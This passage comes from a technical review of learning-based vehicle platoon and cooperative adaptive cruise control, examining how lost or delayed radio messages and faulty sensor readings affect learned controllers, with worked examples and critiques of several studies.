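Recent work has moved towards limiting what the network can do. *Residual Learning-Based Control of Vehicle Platoons with ℓ₂ Stability Guarantees* (2026) adds a learned correction to a conventional controller, as Jiang and colleagues do, but also limits that correction. The conventional controller supplies most of the control command, and an observer estimates disturbances that the vehicle model doesn't explain. The correction comes from a recurrent equilibrium network, whose structure caps the energy of its output relative to the energy of its input, whatever it learns in training. If the cap is low enough, the design guarantees string stability for the whole platoon, even in manoeuvres that weren't tested, but it doesn't guarantee that the vehicles won't collide.

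Other recent designs deal with traffic in which only some vehicles have radios. *Platooning Connected, Autonomous, and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reviews several, including a controller by Liu and colleagues (2026) that guarantees string stability when human-driven cars travel between automated ones. The paper's own policy groups vehicles into platoons and leaves acceleration to other controllers. Cars without radios can join because automated cars measure their motion and broadcast it to the rest. In simulation, when few vehicles were automated and connected, the policy cut the peak of a collision-risk index based on time to collision by 53%.

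Qin and colleagues train with a central critic and let each vehicle decide from local observations. Their simulation neglects radio delay and sensor processing time. It also dissolves the platoon instantly if a member loses track of any other vehicle's state, although a real car needs time to open its gap.

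## What happens when messages between vehicles are lost?

A car that misses a message knows less about the traffic ahead. The loss can also change its policy's inputs, sometimes by a lot, even when no vehicle has moved abruptly. The car then brakes or accelerates because of the lost message rather than a change in traffic.

### How a lost link makes a car jerk

Shi's 2023 dissertation, *Mixed Platoon Control Strategy of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, which includes work first published in 2022, describes this mechanism in simulated platoons. Each car can use data from up to five cars ahead. For each of those cars, it calculates a spacing error, the actual distance minus the desired distance at the current speed with a 1-second time gap. It averages these errors, giving nearer cars more weight, and averages the speed differences in the same way. The policy receives only these two averages.

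With three cars ahead, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Suppose the spacing errors are 1, 3 and 5 metres.

| Working links | Weighted average | Policy's input |
|---|---|---|
| All three | (½ × 1 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 5) / 1 | 2.5 m |
| First and second | (½ × 1 + ¼ × 3) / ¾ | 1.67 m |
| First only | (½ × 1) / ½ | 1 m |

If the third link drops, the input falls by 0.83 metres within one 0.1-second step, and it jumps back when the link returns. Any controller that averages over the working links has this problem, whether or not it uses a neural network. A linear law with a gain of 0.8 on the spacing error would change its command by 0.67 m/s² in that step, a jerk of 6.7 m/s³.

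Links fail in Shi's simulation because the cars' transmissions interfere with one another. A message arrives if this ratio exceeds 0.055:

P·x^(−α) / (sum of P·x^(−α) over the other transmitting cars + noise)

Here P is the transmission power, x is the distance to the receiver and α is the rate at which signals fade with distance. For example, with five evenly spaced cars ahead, equal power, α = 2 and no noise, the third car's ratio is 0.082 and the fourth's is 0.045, so the third car's message gets through and the fourth's does not. Random noise and changing gaps repeatedly move a ratio near the threshold above and below it. In Shi's runs, links to the three nearest cars were reliable and links to cars farther ahead were intermittent.

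The link to the nearest car never fails in this model, because on-board sensors measure that car's distance and speed. The policy also does not use transmitted acceleration. At worst, therefore, a radio failure leaves the car with a learned form of ACC that follows at a gap of 1 second. This is a much milder test than removing the acceleration signal from a linear CACC controller, which relies on it for most of its early braking.

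### Delaying the use of a restored link

Shi's remedy applies when a lost link is restored. The car calculates how much the restored data would change the averaged spacing error in one step, and keeps ignoring the link if the change is larger than a threshold q. With q set to 0.03 metres, the car in the example would ignore the third vehicle until including it changed the average by 3 centimetres or less.

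The rule can't soften the first jump, when the link drops, because the data are already gone. It helps with flickering links because further failures don't affect the input while the car is ignoring the link.

Shi tested the rule on an unreliable link to the fourth car ahead. While the link was unstable, the jerk in the car's command ranged from 1.1 to 5.5 m/s³ if the car used everything it received, but stayed below 0.5 m/s³ if it ignored the fourth car. Between these extremes, raising q from 0.01 to 0.25 metres increased the share of received messages that the car used from 28.4% to 87.8%, and the average jerk from 0.173 to 0.309 m/s³. The extra data improved the damping of disturbances until q reached about 0.15 metres, after which the added jerk outweighed the benefit. Shi chose a q of 0.03 metres.

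Another option would be to keep using the last known spacing error of the car that lost contact. If the third car's true error changed by 1 metre during the outage, the average would be off by 0.25 metres, compared with the jump of 0.83 metres when the car drops the link. Shi doesn't compare the two options.

With the rule in place, Shi ran a leader and five followers on 180 recorded stretches of congested driving. The fifth follower's damping ratio averaged 0.335, so the platoon removed about two thirds of the leader's fluctuation in acceleration. The platoon's average damping ratio was 11.8% lower than with a learned policy that used only on-board sensors, and 21.7% lower than with a linear CACC controller.

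Shi also reports that the multi-car policy achieves a cost about 75% lower than the sensor-only policy when the cost measures each car's errors relative to all the cars ahead. But the multi-car policy was trained to minimise this cost, while the sensor-only policy's training considered only the nearest car, so the 11.8% is the fairer measure of how much unreliable messages help. Shi doesn't say whether the linear controller was tested with the same failing links.

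### Bursts of lost messages

An average loss rate is a poor guide to how long a car goes without data. Consider two channels that each carry ten messages a second and lose 10% of them. In the first, losses are independent, and an outage usually lasts a tenth of a second. In the second, the chance of losing a message is 90% if the previous one was lost and about 1% otherwise. On average, this second channel delivers messages for nine seconds and then loses them all for one second, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 30 metres.

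*Learning-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Mirwald et al., 2021) trains policies on a channel of the second kind, known as a Gilbert–Elliott model. It simulates one follower, with a time gap of 0.74 seconds, behind a leader that replays recorded human driving. The leader sends its acceleration, which arrives 0.1 seconds late. When a message is lost, the policy receives −10 m/s² in its place. The leader can't brake that hard, so a policy that receives this value in training can learn that it means "no message". A policy trained on a perfect channel has never received it and may respond as if the leader were making an extreme emergency stop.

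Policies trained with bursts of message loss kept their distance better and used less energy when bursts occurred in the test. They relied less on the transmitted acceleration, so most of their results were slightly worse than the other policies' when communication was perfect.

The policies were not reliably safe, however. Mirwald and colleagues stopped a run if the cars collided, the gap exceeded 50 metres or the speeds differed by more than 5 m/s. With perfect communication, each selected policy failed in this way on one of 93 test drives. With bursts of lost messages, the policies trained on such bursts failed on several. Each policy came from the best of nine training runs for its design, and the selection favoured runs with the fewest failures on the same test drives, so a typical run would probably do worse.

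A hard limit on the follower's acceleration and braking may have contributed. To prevent the follower from amplifying disturbances, the limit keeps both just below the strongest value received from the leader in the past two seconds, or 0.1 m/s² if that is larger. Only messages that arrive count towards the limit. If the leader has been cruising steadily and brakes hard just as a burst begins, the follower's sensors show the gap closing, but the limit allows almost no braking until a message gets through. Mirwald and colleagues blame the limit for the failure under perfect communication, which came in an emergency stop, and suggest relaxing it when the gap is short. They don't examine its role during bursts.

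### Sending plans ahead

A car can prepare for a burst of lost messages by storing data in advance. *System-theoretic Framework for Intent Sharing in Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Li, Liu and colleagues) distinguishes status sharing, in which vehicles send their current state, from the newer intent sharing, in which they also send what they plan to do next. If the leader sends its planned accelerations for the next two seconds, the follower can store them in a buffer and read from it during an outage.

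Mirwald and colleagues tested this with messages that contained 1, 2 or 20 acceleration values, the longest reaching 1.9 seconds ahead. Neither longer message helped policies that had trained with bursts and aimed only to keep the right distance. For policies that also aimed to save energy, longer messages reduced energy use but increased the spacing error. Mirwald and colleagues suggest that two values already contain enough information for keeping a distance and that the rest make the function harder to learn, much as some extra inputs did in the experiments of Lei and colleagues.

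These tests also favored buffering, because the leader's planned accelerations in the simulation always matched its actual ones. A real driver changes plans, especially in an emergency.

### Holding the last value

The simplest remedy is to keep using the last message until a new one arrives. Cai and Bouroche (2024), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control of CAVs in Mixed Traffic*, did this with the speeds and positions exchanged between cars. Five automated cars followed a simulated human driver for 60 seconds, and the channel lost 10%, 30% or 50% of packets. The table gives the congestion index, where a value above 2 means very heavy congestion.

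| Controller | 10% loss | 30% loss | 50% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars trained together | 1.247 | 1.326 | 1.449 |
| Single-agent training | 1.253 | 1.387 | 1.597 |
| Single-agent training, direct output | 1.392 | 1.517 | 1.684 |

The first two controllers draw each acceleration from a probability distribution that the network produces, while the third calculates it directly. When 10% of messages were lost, training the cars together made almost no difference. At 50%, the jointly trained cars scored 9% better than the cars in the second row. The jointly trained cars' index still rose by 16% between the lowest and highest loss rates.

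Part of this congestion may arise because cars reuse the last data they received when a message is lost. The old position is wrong immediately, even if the car ahead is driving at a steady speed. At 30 m/s, each lost message leaves the reported position another 3 metres behind the true one. If losses are independent and a fraction p of messages is lost, the data is p/(1 − p) steps old on average, which gives an error of 0.3 metres at 10% loss and 3 metres at 50%. The car ahead appears closer than it is, so a follower that relies on this position will hang back. The follower could remove most of the error by adding the last reported speed times the elapsed time to the last reported position.

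These results are hard to interpret further. Cai and Bouroche give no figure for a channel without loss, and no gaps or collision counts at 30% and 50%. Their reward, as printed, also increases as a car strays from the desired gap, which is the opposite of what they intend unless the weight on that term is negative. They don't state the weight's value.

### Falling back by degrees

A car can also stop relying on messages and switch to ACC, but ACC usually needs a longer gap. In *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Variable Time Headway for Graceful Degradation*, Böhm and colleagues (2026) propose a model-based controller that lengthens the time gap as network quality declines, rather than keeping the gap fixed or switching modes completely. They tested it in simulation and on small-scale vehicles.

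A gradual change disturbs the traffic behind less. At 30 m/s, a car dropping back at 1 m/s takes about six seconds to widen its gap from 0.6 to 0.8 seconds, compared with 15 seconds for a full switch to ACC. But the car has to detect the decline several seconds before it needs the extra room, and a burst of losses may begin without warning.

The remedies differ most when the leader brakes. The next table shows the result of applying each one to the linear law, with a gain of 0.4 on the leader's acceleration, when the leader brakes at 5 m/s².

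| Remedy | Leader is already braking when the burst begins | Leader starts braking during the burst |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the radio term | The command loses 2 m/s² of braking at once | The car reacts only through its sensors |
| Hold the last acceleration | Braking continues, and lasts too long if the leader stops braking | The held value is zero, so the car reacts only through its sensors |
| Follow a buffered plan | The command is right as long as the leader keeps to its plan | The command is right only if the leader had planned to brake |
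| Lengthen the gap beforehand | The car has more room | The car has more room |

Holding and buffering keep the ride smooth through an outage, but neither protects against an emergency that begins during one. The car then needs enough distance from the vehicle ahead or a quick response based on its own sensors. Wu, Lin and Eskandarian (2019) improved the sensor-based response by estimating the leader's acceleration during an outage with a Kalman filter, a standard method of estimating hidden quantities from noisy measurements. A learned policy could use this estimate in place of a missing message.

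### Learning which cars to listen to

If some links are unreliable, a car might do better by choosing which ones to use. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *DCT-MARL*, trained cars to make this choice (Yan Shi, a co-author, is not the author of the dissertation above). Their method works in several steps:

1. During training, a central critic estimates the value of the cars' combined actions. From these estimates, the program calculates how car A's choice of action would change if it took car B's action into account.
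2. If the change is large, the program labels B as relevant to A. A small network learns to predict this label from A's own observations and B's identity.
3. While driving, a second network picks a limited number of partners from the cars whose messages arrive. If one car's messages stop, it can pick another.
4. The design weights each partner by its place in the platoon, halving the weight for every place farther away, and the policy turns the result into an acceleration.

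Suppose a car has chosen the nearest car ahead, the second car ahead and the nearest car behind, with weights of 40%, 20% and 40%. If it loses the link to the second car ahead, the other two weights rise to 50% each, so in principle the inputs can still jump, as in Shi's design.

The policy also receives its own last command and the age of the latest data, which help it handle late messages. Its reward penalises spacing errors, speed errors, jerk and, with the largest weight, any gap below a safe minimum.

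Xu and colleagues simulated five vehicles following a leader whose motion had been recorded. Their radio model accounts for obstacles, rapid fading caused by reflections, and the gradual weakening of signals with distance, and it produces both message losses and delays. They compared DCT-MARL with four other controllers on an instability index, which averages the squared errors in spacing and relative speed, so lower values are better.

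| Controller | First follower | Third follower | Fifth follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| DWOC: model-based, adjusts weights to link quality | 0.109 | 0.266 | 0.312 |
| DEC-MARL: learned, fixed partners, allows for delay | 0.114 | 0.167 | 0.279 |
| D³PG: learned, one agent, changing partners | 0.097 | 0.154 | 0.221 |
| LEB-MARL: learned partners, ignores link quality | 0.103 | 0.134 | 0.221 |
| DCT-MARL | 0.086 | 0.088 | 0.103 |

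The controllers perform similarly at the front of the platoon but diverge sharply toward the back. From the first follower to the fifth, the index nearly triples under DWOC and more than doubles under the other three learned controllers, but rises by only 20% under DCT-MARL. DCT-MARL also gives the last car the smoothest ride, with a comfort score of 0.775 against 0.302 to 0.629 for the others, so any jumps caused by changing partners do not spoil its overall result.

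The comparison with DEC-MARL suggests that choosing partners matters, and the comparison with LEB-MARL suggests that the choice should take link quality into account. But the algorithms also differ in other ways, and Xu and colleagues did not remove parts of their own design one at a time to measure how much each contributes. They found that cars made considerable use of data from vehicles behind them, but this doesn't show that the data helped. Data from behind slightly worsened the results of Lei and colleagues.

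More seriously, Xu and colleagues don't report how many messages were lost, which could have been one in a hundred or one in three. They also don't vary the loss rate, count collisions or separate the effect of loss from that of delay. The index is an average of squared errors, so, like the rewards discussed earlier, it can be good even if the platoon was briefly in danger.

### Learned and model-based controllers under loss

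Model-based controllers can also adapt to failing links. Shi describes two linear designs from 2020 that first choose the links to use over the coming period to make string stability as likely as possible, then calculate suitable gains. Shi objects that because these steps are separate, the links and the control can't change together from moment to moment. Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2020) designed a controller for limited radio range, random loss and varying delay, in which the set of vehicles that a car receives messages from changes with distance. Vegamoor, Rathinam and Darbha (2021) derived a minimum safe time gap under loss and delay, a kind of result that none of the learned designs in this section provides.

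The clearest comparison of the two approaches is between DCT-MARL, which is learned, and DWOC, which is model-based, because both were tested with the same loss and delay. DCT-MARL's index for the last car was a third of DWOC's. Xu and colleagues argue that model-based methods depend on accurate models and adapt poorly to conditions the models leave out. That can't explain much of this result, because their simulated cars follow a simple linear model with a single lag, which should suit a model-based controller. The choice of measure may explain more, because DCT-MARL's reward penalises errors in spacing and speed, and the index measures nearly the same thing.

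The other comparisons are weaker. It is unclear whether Shi's linear controller was tested with lost messages. Mirwald and colleagues compared their policies with a conventional controller that uses the leader's transmitted acceleration. Their policies cut the typical spacing error by 78.7%, but only with perfect communication. None of these studies includes a model-based controller that combines a filter for missing accelerations with a gap that grows as the network deteriorates, although both techniques already exist.

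### Loss rates not seen in training

A policy trained with lost messages will eventually have to work over a worse channel than the one in its simulator. The most direct evidence of what happens then comes from a small, very simplified experiment. In *An Effect of Communication Error towards Cooperation of Vehicles Equipped with CACC*, Ishikawa and Arai (2017) simulated 25 vehicles on a circular road of 100 cells. Five had CACC and learned when to slow down to prevent traffic jams, using the speed and position of the next CACC car ahead. The other 20 occasionally braked at random, as human drivers do. When communication failed, the learning car received the value "cannot connect".

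The cars learned for two million steps. Ishikawa and Arai then stopped the learning and measured traffic flow over another million steps. They tested failure rates from 10% to 90%, with 50 runs for each setting.

| Failures in training | Failures in the test | Traffic flow |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The baseline |
| Yes | Yes | Lower than the baseline |
| No | Yes | Lower than with failures in both |
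| Yes | No | Higher than the baseline for failure rates of 10% to 80% |

Cars that had trained without failures did worse when failures appeared, because they had hardly learned what to do in states that only a failure produces. More surprisingly, cars that had trained with failures did better on a perfect channel than cars that had trained without them (last row). Ishikawa and Arai say that this needs further analysis. One possible reason is that five cars were learning at once, and hiding them from each other some of the time made each car's training less dependent on the others' changing behaviour. In the study by Mirwald and colleagues, where only one car learned, training with losses mostly made performance slightly worse when communication was perfect.

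Both studies show that when messages are lost, policies trained with some message loss do better than those trained with none. Neither study tests a policy trained at one loss rate on a channel with a higher one. Cai and Bouroche test three rates, but they train with varying levels of loss and don't list them, so 50% may or may not have been new to their policies. Shi tests the trained controller at 20 and 30 m/s, where longer gaps between vehicles should change which links fail, but reports no loss rates for those runs.

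How a design represents missing data should affect how well it works at a loss rate it wasn't trained on. If it reuses the last value without marking it as old, the policy cannot distinguish fresh data from stale, so at best it learns to rely on every value to a degree that suits the training loss rate. If that rate is 10%, nine values in ten are fresh and the policy can reasonably rely on them heavily, but the same reliance is too much at 50% loss. A marker such as "cannot connect" avoids this problem because a single missing message gives the policy the same input at any loss rate.

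But a marker doesn't show how long messages have been missing. If training included only isolated losses, the policy may have learned that it is safe to wait for the next message. In a one-second burst of losses, a policy without memory would receive the marker ten times in a row and respond each time as if it were the first.

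## What happens when messages arrive late?

A late message accurately describes the car ahead at an earlier moment. If that car is braking at 6 m/s², a message 0.1 seconds old overstates its speed by 0.6 m/s, and one 0.5 seconds old overstates it by 3 m/s. If the follower estimates the car's present position by assuming that it kept its reported speed, the estimate is 0.03 metres too far ahead after 0.1 seconds and 0.75 metres after 0.5 seconds. With gains of 0.8 on the gap and 1 on the speed difference, as in the linear law above, the errors at 0.5 seconds would reduce the follower's braking by 3.6 m/s².

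A car with working radar avoids most of the harm from late messages, because it measures the gap and relative speed itself and only the transmitted acceleration is late. Some of the studies below instead assume that all of a car's information about its neighbours is late, which makes delay more harmful.

### Why the latest observation is not enough

Most reinforcement learning methods assume the Markov property, that the present state and action are enough to predict what happens next. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) explains that delay breaks this assumption because what happens next also depends on earlier states and commands that the latest observation doesn't show.

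Suppose a follower's latest data are half a second old and show that it is 2 metres too close. If it has been braking at 2 m/s² since then, it is now 1 m/s slower than if it had held its speed, so it needs less further braking. A policy that receives only the old observation gives the same command whether or not the car has braked. It may keep braking for an error that it has already corrected, then accelerate too long to recover, so the car oscillates.

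State augmentation adds the missing commands to the input:

input = (observation from τ steps ago, commands from the last τ steps)

The network can then learn to work out the car's present motion from its old motion and the commands issued since then. Altman and Nain proved in 1992 that this turns a problem with a constant delay into an ordinary one without delay, and that the best policy for the new problem is also best for the original. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) builds on this result. The best policy still has to act on old data, so it can perform worse than the best policy would without delay.

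The policy needs the commands issued since the observation, and their number varies with the delay, but an ordinary network takes an input of fixed size. Designers therefore supply enough past commands to cover the longest expected delay, and include the delay as another input. If the input holds five commands and the observation is two steps old, only the last two commands came after the observation. The policy uses the delay value to separate those two from the earlier three.

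The size of the input depends on the longest delay, not the typical one. A policy that makes 20 decisions a second and observes four quantities needs 10 inputs for delays of up to 0.25 seconds, and 45 for delays of up to 2 seconds. Alves Neto notes that longer inputs can slow learning. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, doesn't need a fixed number of past commands, but it takes more computation to train and has difficulty linking a reward to much earlier events.

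### Delays from a simulated radio queue

*Multi-Timescale Control and Communications with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2023) tested state augmentation in a platoon with a detailed radio model. Four followers drove behind a leader that replayed recorded human driving, with a time gap of 1 second. Each follower trained its own DDPG policy and received radio messages giving the position, speed and acceleration of the car directly ahead. The design pairs each message with the follower's own measurements from the same past moment, so the policy doesn't receive the follower's own current speed either.

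Each car adds a message to a queue every 0.05 seconds and sends the messages in order. It shares its channels with other vehicles' uploads to a base station, and interference affects how fast the queue empties. The delay, in 0.05-second steps, is the number of messages still in the queue, rounded up, plus one. If half a message is left, the following car uses the message before it, which is two steps (0.1 seconds) old.

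The full policy, MTCC-PC, receives the old observation, past commands and the delay. The table compares it with two alternatives over 100 six-second test drives. The score adds up penalties for gap error, speed error, strong commands and jerk, so zero would be perfect.

| Policy | Delays in training | Extra inputs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTCC-PC | From the simulated radio | Past commands and delay | −1.98 |
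| Without augmentation | From the simulated radio | None | −3.71 |
| Trained on random delays | Drawn evenly from 0.05 to 0.25 s | Past commands and delay | −4.10 |

Removing both past commands and the delay from the inputs nearly doubled the penalty, but this comparison doesn't show how much each one helps. Past commands may matter less in a car that uses its own current speed, which already reflects most of what those commands did.

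The policy trained on random delays did worst even though it had the extra inputs. In training, the delay at each step was independent of the one before. In a real queue, a car's newest message ages by at most one step at a time, so the delay rises gradually and falls when a newer message arrives. Independent delays can jump from 0.05 to 0.25 seconds in one step, as if the car had lost a message it already held. Adding delay to training therefore helps less if the delays follow an unrealistic pattern.

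These differences are large as percentages but small on the road. A gap error of 10 metres subtracts one point per step, so the average gap error can't have been more than about 7 centimetres for the best policy and 15 for the worst. The drives started at 10 m/s with gaps within half a metre of the target. Liu, Lei and colleagues don't report collision counts or the spread between training runs, so their results show which policy tracks better in mild conditions but don't establish which is safer in an emergency.

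### Sending messages when they matter

In the second part of this work, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2023) also used reinforcement learning to control the radio. They proved that a follower could calculate its current situation exactly from the last message it received and every control command the car ahead had applied since sending it. The harm from delay therefore depends on how much those commands have changed. If the car ahead is holding a steady command, an old message is nearly as useful as a new one.

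Their scheduler decides every millisecond whether a car transmits, on which channel and at what power. Its reward combines the data rate of other vehicles' uploads with the value that the follower loses by acting on old data:

loss = value of the best action on current data − value of the action the follower actually took

Both values come from a critic trained without delay. Lei, Liu and colleagues compared this scheduler with one that tries to deliver each message quickly and one that minimises the age of the follower's data. All three schedulers used the same driving policy.

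| Scheduler | Data rate of other uploads (Mbps) | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs messages by their value to the follower | 4.40 | −1.54 |
| Delivers messages quickly | 3.66 | −1.42 |
| Minimises the age of data | 3.64 | −1.42 |

The first scheduler carried about 20% more of the other traffic, but the driving score was 8% worse. In the drive that Lei, Liu and colleagues examined closely, the scheduler kept delays to the minimum when the car ahead changed its command sharply and allowed longer delays when that car drove steadily.

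This could cause a problem if the car ahead brakes hard after a quiet period. Messages leave the queue in order, so news of the braking has to wait behind older messages. The two comparison schedulers avoid this wait by replacing old messages with the newest one. Lei, Liu and colleagues don't test emergency stops separately.

Even a policy trained with delayed messages performs worse when delays are longer. MTCC-PC scored −1.42 when every message was only 0.05 seconds old, but −1.98 when radio transmissions were chosen at random. The longer delays increased its penalty by about 39%, even with state augmentation.

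### Delay when several cars learn together

*Delay-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies state augmentation to cars that train together, using a method adapted from *Delay-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative and Competitive Environments* (2020). The simulation adds up the delays from radio, sensors and actuators and treats the total as a fixed wait of 0.5 seconds before each command takes effect. Each car makes ten decisions a second, so its input includes the five commands still waiting. During training, a central critic receives the inputs from all the cars, so it has to handle 40 waiting commands in an eight-car platoon.

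The network outputs an acceleration and two gains for the optimal velocity model, which uses them to calculate a second acceleration. The design also has a filter that picks whichever acceleration gives the higher immediate reward. Liu, Wang and colleagues ran 50 tests with eight cars on each of two tasks, catching up with the vehicle ahead and slowing down. They compared their design with MADDPG, NeurComm and ConseNet, in which neighbouring cars share what their critics have learned.

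| Method | Collisions, catching up | Collisions, slowing down | Average reward, catching up | Average reward, slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-aware design | 0 | 3 | −36.6 | −60.3 |
| ConseNet | 0 | 12 | −30.9 | −142.7 |
| MADDPG | 27 | 50 | −636.2 | −488.4 |
| NeurComm | 50 | 50 | −667.8 | −750.8 |

The delay-aware design had far fewer collisions than MADDPG and NeurComm, but three in 50 is still a lot for a system meant to drive cars. Liu, Wang and colleagues' own figures show that ConseNet earned a better reward when catching up, with both five and eight cars, although they write that the delay-aware design beat the other methods in every scenario. With ten cars, ConseNet's reward fell to −390.1, against −43.4 for the delay-aware design.

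The experiment doesn't show that state augmentation caused the improvement. The delay-aware design also has the filter and an attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give each car's data, and Liu, Wang and colleagues don't test it without these parts. All their results use the same 0.5-second delay, so they don't show how the methods perform without delay. Because this delay is a fixed total, the results also don't show which kind of delay causes the harm. When radio data arrive late, a car can still react to its own sensors immediately, but a delay in carrying out commands slows every reaction.

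Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) deal with delays that vary over time, in traffic that mixes automated and human-driven cars. They train with MADDPG, and each car acts on partial observations. Xu and colleagues call this method DEC-MARL in their comparison. The channel in that comparison also lost messages, so the comparison doesn't measure how well the method handles delay alone.

More recently, *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) trained vehicles with delays that varied between 0 and 5 and compared this with training at several fixed delays. Longer fixed delays reduced performance and made training more erratic, but the policies still learned. This agrees with the results from platoons, although these vehicles also had a safety shield that could override the policy. Training became unstable without the shield, so the policy's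 tolerance of delay didn't come from its inputs alone.

### Delays longer than any in training

A policy with a fixed command history cannot properly use a message older than that history. Suppose it stores the last five commands, spaced 0.05 seconds apart, and receives a message 0.5 seconds old. Ten commands have followed the observation, but the policy has only the last five. The delay value is also larger than any in its training. Capping the delay input at 0.25 seconds would keep it within the training range, but would make the data appear newer than they are.

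No published experiment appears to have trained a CACC policy on delays up to a set maximum and then deliberately tested it on longer ones. The closest evidence comes from a failed version of a scheduler developed by Lei, Liu and colleagues. The scheduler gets feedback on how its choices affected driving only once in every 50 decisions, so they used a training technique that replays those moments more often. Without it, the scheduler gave priority to other vehicles' uploads, and the driving score fell to −28.19, about 18 times the penalty under the full scheduler. Very late messages probably caused the drop, but they don't report how long the delays were.

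Changing the pattern of delays isn't always so harmful. The driving policy was trained with random transmissions but still worked well with the scheduler that weighs each message's value. Retraining it on that scheduler's delays improved its score only from about −1.55 to −1.49.

Research outside driving hasn't settled the question either. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) trained several methods on delays of 0 to 20 steps, then tested them on delays of 0 to 10, 10 to 20 and close to 10. Its method, DA-Dreamer, did much better with shorter delays and remained stable with longer ones, but every test stayed within the range used in training. The paper notes that a competing method with a fixed command history can't be applied to delays longer than those it was trained on.

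Much longer delays are possible if an attacker holds messages back. *Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing* (2026) tested several delays, including one of 2 seconds, in vehicle-in-the-loop tests, which connect a vehicle to a simulation. Delay made the control jerkier and increased control effort. Two versions of the controller that shared planned actions kept their speed closer to normal than the version that didn't. One of the two prioritized keeping a safe gap and could need stronger corrections when the delay was severe. The experiment didn't test whether a policy can handle delays beyond its training.

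A simpler option is to treat any message older than the training limit as lost. The car could then use a fallback or a policy trained with missing messages. MTCC-PC wasn't trained with them, because its simulation assumes the queue never overflows and no message is lost.

### Unknown delays and clocks that disagree

When delays vary, state augmentation requires knowing how old the car's data are. In the platoon of Liu, Lei and colleagues, the sender reports its queue length in a separate control signal at the start of every step, and the follower calculates the delay from it. The cars don't need to compare clocks, but the method assumes that the control signal arrives on time even when the main message doesn't. Their policy without augmentation shows what can happen when the delay is unknown, but it also lacked past commands, so no result isolates the effect of not knowing the delay.

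*Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) points out that many methods assume a known maximum delay and plan for it even when the actual delay is much shorter. Its method instead prepares commands for a range of possible delays and adapts to the delays that occur. This outperformed earlier methods in simulated locomotion tasks, some with delays measured on real systems, but it hasn't been tried on a platoon. There, a follower that plans for the worst case by treating every message as 0.5 seconds old could lose much of the early warning that lets it drive close to the car ahead.

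DCT-MARL estimates the delay from timestamps, so the estimate is accurate only if the two cars' clocks agree. If the sender's clock is 0.1 seconds slow, a message that is 0.3 seconds old appears to be 0.4 seconds old. At 30 m/s, a follower that uses this age to project the sender's position forward will place it 3 metres too far ahead. If the follower relies on that position to set its gap, it will settle 3 metres too close. If the sender's clock is fast, the follower will settle too far back, and a very recent message may have a timestamp later than its arrival time.

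No published results show how the learned controllers described here perform with clock errors. Training with perfect timestamps doesn't teach a policy to discount inaccurate ones, and a constant clock error would make the age of every message wrong by the same amount.

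## What happens when the measurements are wrong?

A car that loses its radio link can fall back on its own sensors, but if their measurements are wrong, the fallback is wrong too. The harm depends on the kind of error and on how strongly the policy responds to the affected input.

### How an error passes through a policy

If a sensor overestimates the gap, the car settles too close by the same amount, whether a formula or a neural network keeps the measured gap on target. Errors in other inputs also shift the gap. Under the linear law with gains of 0.8 on the gap and 1 on the speed difference, measuring the relative speed 0.5 m/s too high makes the car settle about 0.6 metres too close.

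Random noise mostly averages out over time, but it makes the ride rough. Suppose a policy changes its command by 0.5 m/s² for every metre of gap error. It receives a reading every 0.1 seconds, and each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The command then varies with a standard deviation of 0.15 m/s². Jerk depends on the difference between successive commands, so its standard deviation is:

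√2 × 0.15 / 0.1 ≈ 2.1 m/s³

The engine and brakes smooth out part of this. If they close half the difference between the actual and commanded acceleration at each step, the car's own jerk has a standard deviation of about 0.9 m/s³.

Averaging the last five readings would cut the jerk in the command to a fifth, but the average would reflect the gap about 0.2 seconds earlier, so the controller would react later. A Kalman filter does better because it combines each reading with a prediction of how the cars are moving, but it also responds late when the car ahead does something the prediction didn't include.

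A neural network's gain varies with its inputs. For example, it may respond weakly to a gap error at long distances and strongly at short ones, so noise that is harmless at long distances can cause hard braking at short ones.

Frozen readings are more dangerous. Suppose a car is following another at 30 m/s with a gap of 18 metres, again leaving out the standstill distance, when its radar freezes. The controller keeps receiving the same gap and a relative speed of zero. If the car ahead then brakes at 5 m/s², a following car with ACC holds its speed and closes the gap in about 2.7 seconds.

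The radio term in CACC gives only limited help when the gap reading freezes. With a gain of 0.4, it commands 2 m/s² of braking. But as the car slows, its desired gap shrinks while the frozen reading stays at 18 metres, so the gap term commands acceleration. The two terms cancel once the car has slowed by about 4 m/s.

If a reading is missing, the software still has to give the network a number. Entering zero for the gap would indicate an imminent crash, and entering the sensor's maximum range would indicate an empty road. Mirwald and colleagues used an impossible value to mark lost messages. The same method could mark a missing gap, but the network would have to be trained with that value.

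Radio messages can help expose a faulty sensor. The car's own speed plus the measured relative speed should equal the speed the car ahead reports. In the frozen-radar example, the two differ by 1.5 m/s after 0.3 seconds. A constant gap error of 2 metres is harder to detect from the messages, because the satellite positions in them can be off by as much.

### Noise in a learned ACC

In *Multi-leader Adaptive Cruise Control Systems considering Sensor Measurement Uncertainties*, Ni (2022) trained ACC policies and measured how noise affected them. The cars don't use radio. One version follows the car ahead with a time gap of 1 second. Another also measures the second car ahead and tries to stay 2 seconds behind it. The reward penalises gap errors and jerk, weighted either 0.5 each, or 0.9 for gap errors and 0.1 for jerk.

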